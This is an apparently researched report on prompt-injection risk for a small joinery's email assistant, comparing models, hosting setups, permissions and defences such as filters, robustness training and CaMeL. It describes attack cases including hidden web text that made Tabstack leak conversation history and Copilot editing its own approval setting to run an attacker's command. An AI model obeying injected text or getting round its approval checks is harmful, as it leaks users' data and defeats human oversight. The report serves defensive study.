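General ability doesn't explain much either. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with the models' scores on a test of graduate-level science questions and found a correlation of −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had almost the same science score, about 85%, but attacks worked on Gemini nearly twice as often. Among the three Claude models, the more capable ones were also more resistant, though all three probably had similar training.

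A model's release date matters a great deal. In the transfer test, the attack set worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of this drop is an artefact, because 344 of the attacks had already worked on the older model. But even if all 344 had worked again, the older model's rate on the remaining attacks would still be about 37%. The difference between these two generations of one company's closed models is therefore larger than the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2. Any comparison between last year's open-weight model and this year's closed one partly reflects their release dates.

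The remaining explanation is the developer's training, which Dziemian and colleagues also consider the main influence. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked hard on training their models to resist injection, and they sell agents to businesses that ask about this resistance. Developers of open-weight models can do the same work. GLM-5.2's results suggest that Z.ai has done some of it, or at least that its training had a similar effect. The Qwen model that Chen and colleagues retrained is more direct evidence, because its weights were public before and after, and the training alone cut the success rate of injections from 81% to 9%.

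Open-weight models also differ widely from one another. F5, which sells network security products, scores models on their combined resistance to jailbreaks and injection. MiniMax-M2 scores about 80, and various Qwen models score between 60 and 80. The closed Claude Sonnet 5 ranks first at 93. Because the index mixes two kinds of attack, it is weak evidence about injection through email, but it does support F5's advice to judge each model on its own results, whether a provider hosts it or the user downloads it.

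Model size may be the most important difference for the joinery, and these comparisons cover it least. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors that a firm of fifteen is unlikely to own. The open-weight models in the competition were also large. Among those whose names give a size, the smallest had 70 billion parameters. A firm with one good graphics card would run a model closer to 27 billion parameters, probably compressed. The scores of the best open-weight models therefore do not apply to the model the joinery would use.

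The firm could have that model tested. Gray Swan has published its scenarios and grading software, along with 95 attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. A consultant could run the attacks in a day or two against the exact compressed version the joinery uses. Failing would be a good reason to choose another model, but passing would prove much less because the list of attacks is fixed and public.

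## How the risk changes with the place of deployment and the model's permissions

An injection test measures one model, usually in someone else's software. The joinery still has to decide where its model will run and what the assistant may open, send or delete. People easily confuse these two decisions because a model that runs on the firm's own machine can seem to have limited permissions.

### Four places to run a model

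*Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (2026), which examines Dutch institutions, argues that the important question about hosting is who operates the service and governs the data, regardless of the user interface. The table shows who does each in four settings available to the joinery.

| Setting | Who filters and monitors | Who updates the model | Who sees the data | What the model can reach |
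| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed model used as a service | The provider, plus any checks the firm adds | The provider, for all customers at once | The firm, the provider and any go-between | The accounts and tools the firm connects |
| Open-weight model run by an outside host | The host, if it chooses to; otherwise the firm | The host | The firm, the host and any go-between | The accounts and tools the firm connects |
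| Open-weight model on the firm's own server | The firm | The firm | The firm, and anyone who gets into the server | The connected accounts and tools, and other machines on the network unless the firm blocks them |
| Open-weight model on a personal device | The owner or the app's maker | The owner or the app's maker | The owner, if every component is local | Often everything the owner's account can open |

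The last column depends on the program around the model, which need not run in the same place as the weights. OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, runs on the user's own computer, but its model is typically Claude or GPT on a provider's servers. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, explains that the agent by default inherits the privileges of the account that installed it. It can then open any file that the user can, including the access keys it stores for itself, and the user's files and emails may go to the model provider without the user realising.

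### Outside hosts and go-betweens

Firms often rent open-weight models from an outside host because the large ones need expensive hardware. The company in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) used four data-centre processors to run a compressed GLM model for its programmers. This kept the model's traffic on the internal network, but a firm of fifteen people would struggle to justify the cost.

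A customer who rents a hosted model cannot easily tell whether the host is running the published weights, an older version, a compressed copy or a cheaper substitute (*Ventor-QTest*, 2026). *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared hosts in the last quarter of 2025 and found that models with the same name differed in speed, context length, supported formats and error handling. It mentions safety filters and compression as further differences but did not measure them. The researchers work for a company in this market and have an interest in showing that the choice of host matters, though their finding is not surprising.

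For the joinery, an injection test on one host's copy is therefore weak evidence about another host's copy. CAISI did not use hosted services when it assessed GLM-5.2, and warned that tests run through them might give different results, especially on security. Its encouraging findings apply to the copy it ran, and a host's version could be better or worse.

Many customers also reach models through a router, or relay, which forwards requests to one of several providers. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), the router ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so it holds the prompts and tool calls in readable form. It could copy or change them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the router inside sealed hardware that its operator cannot inspect, but ordinary routers lack this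 protection.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses to ordinary requests about code and software setup. However, four relays returned tool calls although the request had switched tools off. None did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The absence of confirmed injections is mildly reassuring, but the requests contained nothing worth stealing, and a dishonest relay might wait for a password before misbehaving. Whatever caused the tool calls, the joinery's own program should refuse any that it has not permitted, because a setting in the request may not take effect.

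### What the firm takes over when it runs the model

If the joinery runs the model on its own server, it at least knows which weights it is using, but it also takes on work that a provider would otherwise do. *LLM4Log* (2026) lists the main duties as securing the server, protecting the document search, and guarding the stored prompts, documents and answers. In its *gpt-oss model card*, OpenAI warns businesses that they may need extra safeguards to reproduce the protections built into its own services.

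Some of these protections are so obscure that a small firm would not know they were missing. For example, some self-hosted serving programs convert a role marker typed as ordinary characters into a real one, so a stranger's email could fake the start of a new turn. OpenClaw's documentation page *Prompt injection* explains that OpenClaw strips these markers from outside content for this reason, and that OpenAI and Anthropic already clean the requests they receive. A joinery that wrote its own assistant would have to learn about this problem and strip the markers itself.

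*Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses* (2026) tested a chatbot platform on a private cloud and found that the models almost never intercepted injections on their own, while an added filter performed consistently with all of them. This suggests that a small firm should not expect a model to catch injections without a filter. It doesn't show that nearly every attack succeeded, because a model can fail to intercept an injection and still not obey it.

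A personal device also limits the size of the model. The smallest setup recommended in OpenClaw's *Local models* is for computers with 8 gigabytes of memory, which can run only small models. *PAAC* (2026) reports that on-device agents are much worse than cloud agents at planning tasks with many steps, and that the gap widens as the context grows. OpenClaw's documentation also warns that small models are easier to hijack and advises against giving them tools or an inbox that strangers can write to. This advice is sensible but has little measurement behind it, because the documentation relies on results from the Gray Swan competition, where most of the models were large.

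### The same model with different permissions

Even if the joinery settles on one model and runs it on its own server, the damage a malicious email can do still depends on what the firm allows the assistant to do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

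The lowest-risk version only answers questions about text that an employee gives it, with no tools and no way to search the firm's files. If an employee pastes in the stranger's email and asks for a summary, the summary may be false, and the employee may send a van on the wrong day. No data leaves the firm, provided the chat window does not load images or links from outside. According to OpenClaw's documentation, small models are usually acceptable for this kind of use, but only when the input is trusted, which the stranger's email is not.

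The next version can also search the inbox and the company documents. An injected instruction can now pull private material into an unrelated answer, such as one customer's bank details into a reply about another customer's stairs. If the assistant cannot send anything, the details get out only if an employee copies them into a message. How much it could reveal depends on how many of the firm's files it can read. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples of permissions that are too broad: a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. A firm of fifteen may well keep wages and price lists in the same shared folder without having thought about it, because the staff know which files to leave alone.

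In the last version, the assistant acts without approval. It can send the bank details itself, so the harm is done before an employee sees anything. The records may do little to reveal the attack afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with access to email, contracts and payments. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through the agent. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

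IMDA recommends letting agents complete low-risk work alone but requiring a person's approval for payments, deletions, running code on live systems and external messages sent on the organisation's behalf. Where possible, it wants the surrounding system to enforce the approval step, because a model can fail to follow an instruction to ask first. The Australian Signals Directorate is stricter and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. That would rule out the joinery's assistant in its present form, because the assistant handles bank details and sends mail. The guidance is mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and a joinery could reasonably accept more risk, but it should do so knowingly.

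### "A local model is safer because the data stays here"

The usual argument for running a model locally is partly right. If the model runs on the joinery's machine, no provider receives the customers' letters, so no provider can store them, lose them in a breach or hand them over to a court. A relay cannot copy them either.

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes how University Hospital Bonn installed DeepSeek-R1 on a single on-premise server with eight graphics processors. The hospital's data protection and security officers approved it for patient records with the names left in, and an official service for more than 10,000 employees now runs on the system.

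Besides hosting the model on site, the hospital placed it and the chat program on an internal network with no route to the outside. Firewall rules allow exceptions only for named private addresses, such as the one used to check staff logins. Automated tests confirm that the blocks work, and the system shuts itself down if a forbidden route opens. In a one-week pilot with 22 radiologists, the monitoring detected no outside connections. No attacks were reported that week, so the pilot provides little evidence of how the system would withstand one. The system's design is a better reason for confidence than the pilot result.

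Nowak and colleagues write that "local deployment does not automatically equate to data security". The hospital now holds the conversations and server logs that a provider would have held, so it has to control who can open them. Its data protection officer limited the storage of chats to 30 days.

The data stays in Bonn because the hospital blocked the ways it could leave. The hospital could do this because its radiologists use the model to correct and translate reports, which doesn't require sending data elsewhere. The joinery's assistant has to process mail from strangers and write to customers. If a stranger's email makes it send out a customer's bank details, running the model locally doesn't prevent the leak. A single laptop can combine all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

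*OpenJarvis* (2026) presents an assistant for personal devices that keeps the model, its memory and its records on the device. Data can still enter or leave the device when a tool contacts an outside service, so the design includes a check for injected instructions in what the tools return.

A single setting can undo even the privacy benefit of running a model locally. OpenClaw's documentation shows how to name a hosted model as a fallback, which takes over when the first model returns an error. A firm that copied such a configuration could send its letters to an outside provider when its own server crashed, while believing that they never left the building. The documentation correctly calls a purely local setup the strongest option for privacy, so a hospital concerned mainly with the legal position of patient records has good reason to choose one. A joinery that worries more about prompt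 injection through a stranger's email gains much less, and may be more exposed if the only model it can run locally is easier to hijack.

### A cloud agent and a local writing aid

In June 2026, the browser company Brave published two attacks that test the argument. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* concerns one product that runs in the cloud and another that runs entirely on the user's computer.

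The cloud product was Tabstack, a Mozilla service that lets AI agents use websites. Brave's researchers asked it to summarise a page they controlled, which contained text invisible to human visitors. Tabstack instead opened a form on another site, filled in the conversation history and submitted it to the researchers without asking for confirmation. The service had a setting for restricting the agent's behaviour, but it was off by default.

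Mozilla confirmed the flaw on 14 May, a day after Brave reported it, and had a fix in place by 1 June. Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* explains that the engineers assumed the model would sometimes still be fooled. They put a program between the agent and the browser. The program lets the agent fill in search boxes and date pickers, but stops it from filling in free-text or sensitive fields and from submitting anything, even a search, to a different site. Customers can exempt sites they trust. Brave checked the fix and found that it worked.

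The local product was Cotypist, a writing aid for Macs that suggests the user's next words in any application. Brave's researchers planted an instruction in a document on the computer. When the user then typed a sentence about the weather in London, Cotypist suggested "banana". More seriously, the researchers could make it suggest the user's login details. Cotypist's makers confirmed the problem on 2 June, a day after Brave reported it. Brave's timeline for Cotypist ends there and lists no fix.

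Cotypist cannot act until the user presses a key to accept a suggestion, so a stolen password would first appear on the user's own screen. Brave considers this risk more manageable than Tabstack's, which seems right, although people who use such tools all day press that key quickly.

Brave concludes that injection does not depend on where a model runs. It has a commercial interest in the subject, because it competes with Mozilla in browsers and has been developing its own assistant, Leo, to browse the web for users (Chaikin and Sahib, *Agentic Browser Security*). Both companies confirmed the facts, but the conclusion needs narrowing. One successful attack on each product proves that a local model can be hijacked, but does not show that local and cloud models are hijacked equally often. Brave suspects that local models are at higher risk because they are usually less powerful, though its two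 demonstrations did not test this.

The difference in damage came from permissions. Tabstack could submit forms, while Cotypist could only make suggestions. A local agent with a browser could have leaked the conversation just as Tabstack did, and a cloud-based writing aid could not have acted without the user's keystroke.

### A calculation with invented figures

The joinery can combine these considerations in a rough estimate. All the figures here are invented, and only the method is meant to be useful. Suppose the assistant processes 2,000 items from outsiders each month, such as emails, attachments and web pages, and 1% of them are malicious. Then

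successful attacks per month = items × share that are malicious × success rate

At a 5% success rate, this gives 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 successful attack a month. At 0.5%, it gives 0.1, or one every ten months. These rates are close to the success rates of attacks against Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.5, respectively, in the Gray Swan competition, though its participants knew more than a stranger would.

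Even if successful attacks average one in ten months, the first could come at any time. The firm would receive 240 malicious items in a year. If each independently had a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success that year would be about 70%. At 5%, a success would be practically certain.

The share of malicious items is the least certain of the three figures. Khodayari and colleagues found injected text on about one archived web page in 124,000. If the 2,000 items were random pages from that archive, the assistant would encounter one injection roughly every five years. But an inbox is a more attractive target than a random web page, and one determined attacker could suddenly raise the share. The firm can reduce its exposure by keeping the assistant away from mail it doesn't need to process, such as junk mail.

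The estimate so far counts successful attacks, whether or not they do harm. Suppose each successful attack makes the assistant try to email a customer's bank details to a stranger. If the assistant can send mail by itself, every successful attack causes a leak. If it can only write drafts, the details leak only when an employee misses the problem and sends the draft. If employees catch nine bad drafts in ten, one successful attack in ten causes a leak.

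| What the assistant may do | Leaks at a 5% success rate | Leaks at a 0.5% success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send mail by itself | One a month | One in ten months |
| Write drafts for an employee to send | One in ten months | One in a hundred months |

With these figures, requiring a person to send each draft helps as much as switching to a model that is ten times harder to hijack. A joinery that kept its letters on its own computers, and could run only the weaker model there, would have no more leaks with a person sending each draft than if it let the stronger model send mail freely. The leaks would probably also be smaller, because an assistant that sends mail by itself could write to the stranger fifty times before anyone checked.

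The drafting rule works only if employees read each draft carefully. An invoice to the right customer with one wrong account number is harder to catch than a draft addressed to an unknown person. Someone who has approved two hundred harmless drafts may stop reading them, and if employees caught only half of the bad ones, the weaker model would leak data every other month. The rule also covers only email, so the model could still leak bank details in the address of a web page, with no draft for anyone to check.

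## What the defences do and what they can guarantee

Having an employee send every draft limits the harm from a malicious email, but it doesn't make the model harder to mislead. Developers also use filters to try to catch injected instructions before the model processes them, and they train the model to resist those instructions. Filters catch some attacks and training makes attacks succeed less often, but neither is guaranteed to stop the next malicious email, because the problem has no complete fix within the model. An ordinary program can enforce limits that are guaranteed to hold, though the guarantee usually covers less than a buyer might hope.

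### Filters that recognise injected instructions

When the joinery's assistant searches the inbox, an input filter works between the search and the model:

1. The program passes each email to a classifier, usually a small model that its developer trained on examples of injected and harmless text.
2. The classifier returns a score for how likely the email is to contain an injected instruction.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the program withholds the email. Otherwise it adds the email to the context.

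A filter guarantees only that the model never receives text scoring above the threshold. Its usefulness depends on new attacks resembling its training examples. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's filter PromptGuard on a small open-weight model, Qwen3 4B, with five sets of fixed attacks in AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. The filter stopped every attack in two sets. In another, 31% still succeeded, compared with 42% without the filter. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which replacing letters with similar-looking digits got injected text past commercial filters up to 100% of the time, and the model behind the filter still followed it.

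Filters of this type also block useful information, since withholding the merchant's email withholds the delivery date as well. With PromptGuard, the share of user tasks that the agent finished while under attack fell from 44% to 26%. The filter caused no measurable drop in performance when there was no attack.

Another approach is to look for hijacked actions instead of suspicious text. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's state just after a tool returns outside text. Before the agent acts, the program reruns the step with a cleaned version of that text, without carrying out any actions. If the planned action changes, the outside text probably caused the original one. The program then removes the instructions from the text, keeps the facts and lets the agent continue.

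No attack succeeded in the AgentDojo tests with three closed models, and the agents finished 76% of user tasks while under attack. False alarms occurred in 2% to 5% of ordinary tasks, and each rerun takes extra time and computation. Legitimate actions also depend on outside text, so a program that detects an email's influence on an action still has to judge whether the employee authorised that action.

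### Training the model to ignore them

Meta SecAlign is the best-documented example of robustness training for open-weight models. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, describe the method:

1. They take ordinary training examples that pair a request with some data, such as "give a recipe for this dish" and "omelette".
2. They insert an unrelated instruction from another example into the data. It goes at the start in 45% of cases and at the end in another 45%. The remaining 10% also contain a fake answer, as if the model had already finished the real task.
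3. The original model writes a good response by answering the request without the injection, and a bad response by answering only the injected instruction.
4. Further training makes the good response more likely relative to the bad one.

An earlier version of the method always put the injected text at the end during training, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own request. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained that way on its own responses finished 15.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 84.5% when the position of the injected text varied.

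Against fixed attacks, training reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 14.7% to 1.9% for the Llama model and from 26.7% to 2.2% for Qwen 3.6 27B, which lost only about two percentage points on ordinary tasks. The trained model runs as fast as the original. But training comes with no guarantee, and it relies on the surrounding program to mark which text the model should distrust. Meta SecAlign adds a separate role for outside data, and the operator's program has to put every email and web page in that role.

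Stronger attacks undo most of the benefit. The adaptive attack that Chen, Peng and colleagues ran on the Qwen model succeeded on 81% of tasks before the model was trained with the Meta SecAlign method and on 79% afterwards. Adaptive testing has also overturned many reports of near-zero attack success rates. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) recounts this for published defences. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues found the same for models that had done well on public benchmarks in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026).

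Chen, Peng and colleagues trace part of the weakness to the formula that guides the training. Meta SecAlign minimises

−log σ( *β* [ log *π*(*g*|*x*)/*π*₀(*g*|*x*) − log *π*(*b*|*x*)/*π*₀(*b*|*x*) ] )

Here *x* is the input with the injection, *g* the good response and *b* the bad one. *π* is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and *π*₀ is the same probability for the original model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly differences count. The formula rewards improvement over the original model's response to the injected input, and so keeps the new model close to one that usually follows the injection.

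The SecPO method changes only the comparison, replacing *π*₀(*g*|*x*) and *π*₀(*b*|*x*) with the original model's probabilities for the same input without the injection. The original model is a good example to follow on that input because nobody is attacking it. The change also makes training push hardest on the examples where the injection had shifted the original model most.

They also trained on stronger attacks. For each example, a search program tried 240 versions of the injected text against the current model and kept the best. This took 18 hours on 16 data-centre processors for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The team then reused these attacks to train the Qwen model, which took less computing. The two changes together cut Qwen's rate to 9%, and the model finished as many ordinary tasks as before.

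This is among the strongest results of late 2026 for a model that anyone can download. On a separate set of 1,838 harder cases, 7.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Each model ran in different agent software, so the three rates can't be used to rank the models. The training covers only text that the agent should never obey, so it doesn't cover cases where an employee asks the agent to follow the steps in a supplier's file.

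### When more attack examples make a weaker defence

Training a model on more successful attacks does not necessarily make it more resistant, according to experiments by He and colleagues. They ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open-weight models on 560 practice tasks, and trained each model on the attacks that had worked. They then attacked the trained models in three new ways on 40 different tasks. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. It also includes results for training on a third collection of attacks, which the researchers made with their own program.

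| Model and type of training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3 4B, copying good examples | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying good examples | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith found more attacks on both models (7,132 against RL-Hammer's 4,282 on Qwen), yet training on its collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings. Two of those differences were only one or two tasks, so most of the evidence comes from the first row. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates come from a stress test. The comparison is also between two trained models, so it doesn't show that either is worse than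 an untrained one.

He and colleagues think that the attack programs kept reusing a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both programs reward variety in wording, so a rephrased trick can count as new. To test this, the researchers used a language model to describe how each successful attack worked, and reduced the descriptions to a short list of strategies. They scored how well each list explained attacks that neither program had produced. For both programs, the score stopped rising early, although the collections of successful attacks kept growing.

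PIPETTE gives its attack program an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy not yet on the list. Its collections were the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen, and they produced the best defence in every row. This suggests that a large collection is not harmful in itself. Variety more likely explains the results, though the researchers also gathered the collections in different ways.

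The table doesn't show how each defence affects performance on ordinary tasks. Copying good examples, which looks like the safest defence, cut the share of these tasks that the Llama model finished from 40% to about 16% with either older collection, and to 30% with PIPETTE's. The full PIPETTE method avoids this loss by training the agent to check, before each step, whether its plan serves the user's request. The method also scores individual words of the agent's output as well as the final result. It reduced the share of the 40 tasks on which an attacker succeeded, with about 250 attempts per task, from 70% to 5% for Qwen 3.6 27B and from 92.5% to 10% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

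### Keeping outside text away from the choice of actions

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, assumes that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. If the joinery used it, the question about Thursday's delivery would go like this:

1. A planning model receives the employee's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program: find the merchant's latest email, extract whether it confirms Thursday, look up the customer's address in the firm's records and, if the answer is yes, send the customer a message.
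2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, processes the email and returns a value in a fixed format, in this case yes or no.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may see it. A value calculated from an email inherits the email's label.
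5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's rules. One rule might forbid sending mail to an address that came from an outsider's email.

If the stranger demands the customer's bank details, the email may completely mislead the second model, but that model can only answer yes or no. The email cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program before anyone opened the email. This guarantee holds however the stranger words the email, provided that the request is trustworthy, the labels are correct, the rules are sensible and the interpreter has no serious bugs. If an employee pastes the stranger's email into the request, the request is no longer trustworthy.

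The guarantee covers the system's actions but not the accuracy of what it tells the customer. The stranger can still change the answer from no to yes, and the customer will then wait at home on Thursday for timber that isn't coming. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also notes that the programs are written in a restricted form of Python, some of whose features make it hard to prove where information can flow.

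Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task performance differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. In tests by He and colleagues, the share of ordinary tasks that Qwen3 4B finished fell only from 62% to 58%. But *Defense Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a drop from 80% to 30% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and almost five times the usual token use, in a sample of only 40 tasks. Given that small sample and the different models tested, the joinery could not predict the effect on its own assistant from either result. It would also have to rebuild the assistant, because CaMeL replaces the usual loop of tool calls.

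Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the whole program before any of it runs. One of their rules is

**AG**(send money → ¬(recipient tainted ∨ amount tainted))

Before the plan runs, a check verifies that no payment on any possible path through the program uses a recipient or an amount from an untrusted source. If the check fails, the planning model receives an example of the failure and tries again. This avoids running a plan that would have failed at the last step, but the check handles loops conservatively and may reject some safe plans.

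AgentSys, by Wen and colleagues, is a looser design that lets the plan change along the way. The main agent hands each tool call to a temporary worker agent, which processes the outside text in its own context and returns only values in an agreed format. This separation alone held the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.2%, and further checks lowered it to 0.8%, with no loss on ordinary tasks. The returned values can still influence what the main agent does next, so AgentSys is more flexible than CaMeL but offers less certainty.

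### Permissions, operating-system limits and approval

The simplest limit is to give the assistant fewer permissions, a principle called least privilege. If the joinery's program offers no tool for deleting files, no email can make the assistant delete one through that program. This guarantee holds as long as the program enforces the permission and no other tool can do the same job. A general command-line tool usually can, and Google's Antigravity used one to get around a block on opening a password file. Least privilege costs almost nothing to run, but somebody has to work out what the assistant needs, and it doesn't prevent misuse of the remaining tools.

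The operating system can enforce limits at a lower level than the agent's own software. Its core, the kernel, handles every attempt to open a file, start a program or connect to a network, whatever instruction led to it. A sandbox uses this to restrict the agent to certain files and connections. This guarantee holds only if the kernel is uncompromised and the settings are correct, and it doesn't cover the meaning of what the agent reads or sends. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if the sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible email.

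Kashyap and colleagues' system, Argus, tries to add some of the missing meaning. It records what the user asked for and compares the agent's operations with that request, using fixed rules for common cases and a less certain analysis of meaning for the rest. When an operation doesn't fit the request, Argus stops only the offending process and lets the agent try another way. It stopped between 61% and 100% of attacks, depending on the model, and preserved 97% to 98% of the agents' usefulness. The kernel can reliably block an operation, but Argus still has to identify which operations to block, and it can miss some attacks.

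Human approval should, in principle, catch what software cannot judge. It guarantees that no listed action happens without a person's consent, provided the agent cannot switch the approval off. GitHub Copilot was able to do this in 2025. Kashyap and colleagues describe how instructions in a file got it to edit a settings file that controlled whether it had to ask before running commands. It then ran the attacker's command without asking. The joinery should therefore keep its approval rule where the assistant has no write permission.

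Approval also takes employees' time and attention. Of the 41 defences that Wang, Li and colleagues reviewed, ten rely on people to write rules or grant permissions. The reviewers leave open how willing and able ordinary users are to do this. At a firm of fifteen, whoever informally handles IT problems would probably write the rules.

### Tests in which the agent must act on what it reads

A defence can achieve a perfect security score by stopping the agent from doing anything. Most test sets hide this problem, because the user's request already specifies every step and the agent loses little by ignoring what it finds. Wang, Li and colleagues built a set of tasks, AgentPI, in which the agent has to rely on outside text in one of five ways. At the joinery, these might be:

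- calling the tool that a procedure names
- copying an account number from an invoice into a payment
- telling the customer about a delivery only if the merchant has confirmed it
- choosing the cheapest of three quotations
- following the steps in a file because the employee said to

Eight defences were tested on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old. The table gives each defence's time and input tokens as a percentage of the undefended agent's.

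| Defence | How it works | Time | Input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 105% | 107% |
| Delimiters | Marks where outside text begins and ends | 94% | 97% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the text | 97% | 101% |
| Instruction | Adds a warning to the prompt | 95% | 103% |
| Tool filter | Offers only the tools that the request seems to need | 84% | 77% |
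| Task Shield | Uses a model to compare each action with the request | 311% | 178% |
| MELON | Reruns steps with the user's request hidden | 192% | 213% |
| Progent | Enforces rules about which tool calls to allow | 79% | 104% |

The first four added little overhead but barely improved security. MELON and Progent almost eliminated attacks that made the agent call a different tool or go beyond what the user had delegated. None of the eight dealt well with attacks that changed a copied value, a condition or a calculation. For example, if an injected instruction replaces the account number on an invoice, the assistant still makes the right kind of payment with the right tool, so a rule about tools doesn't block it.

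Progent's speed is misleading because it often ended tasks early by refusing them, and it finished fewer than three in ten ordinary tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues also judged, from the designs rather than from tests, that 34 of the 41 defences in their review cannot support tasks of this kind. Newer models and defences may do better, but the problem with a wrong account number is not specific to GPT-4o mini. Checking the number against the firm's own supplier records would help more than adding another filter.

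Adding more defences can block more attacks but also make the agent much less useful. Chen, Li and colleagues tested 13 defences alone and in combination, using fixed AgentDojo attacks that succeeded 13.3% of the time against an undefended agent. A combination of four defences reduced this to zero, but the agent then finished only two of 40 ordinary tasks, compared with 32 without any defence. A combination of two, which marked the boundaries of outside text and limited the available tools, let through 0.4% of attacks. The agent still finished 31 tasks and used 40% fewer tokens.

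Most of the four-defence stack's failures came from defences interfering with one another. In a similar combination, one defence added marker characters to all outside text, including a file's number, so the next tool could not find the file. When the researchers repaired one such conflict in the four-defence stack, the agent finished 14 tasks instead of two. The extra defences did not add security against attacks written for each complete stack, which succeeded 8% of the time against both the four-defence and the two-defence versions.

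### What falls to whoever runs the model

If the joinery runs an open-weight model, it has to choose the filters and replace old versions as well as set the permissions.

A model already trained to resist injection, such as the one from Chen, Peng and colleagues, helps but is not enough by itself. The firm's program must put emails, documents and web pages in the role that the training reserved for untrusted data, and strip out any fake role markers they contain. The model has been trained to obey instructions in the employee's role, so the program must not put a stranger's email there.

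Before switching on a filter, the firm can run it over a month of old mail and count the genuine messages it would have withheld. A joinery's inbox is full of polite instructions, such as "please confirm by Friday" and "send the revised drawing", and if a filter blocks one in twenty of them, annoyed staff will soon turn it off. Permissions deserve more of the firm's time, because they hold even when the filter and the training fail. A rule that the assistant may email only addresses already in the customer records would stop it from sending bank details to a stranger, provided it cannot edit those records.

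Tests after any fine-tuning should cover the whole assistant and include ordinary jobs as well as attacks, or the firm may mistake a broken assistant for a secure one. If resistance to attacks has dropped, a consultant could repeat the robustness training with the attacks that Chen, Peng and colleagues published. With Meta SecAlign, owners of the weights, unlike customers of a closed service, can also blend the original and trained weights in any proportion, giving up a little security for a little more ability without further training.

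The firm also needs to test again when it replaces a model, because the same defences can behave differently with a new one. With the two-defence stack, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost one task in 40, while two other models lost six. The firm should keep its test emails, its list of permissions and a record of which version it is running, so that the next replacement takes a day rather than a month. One employee should also be responsible for looking for better versions.
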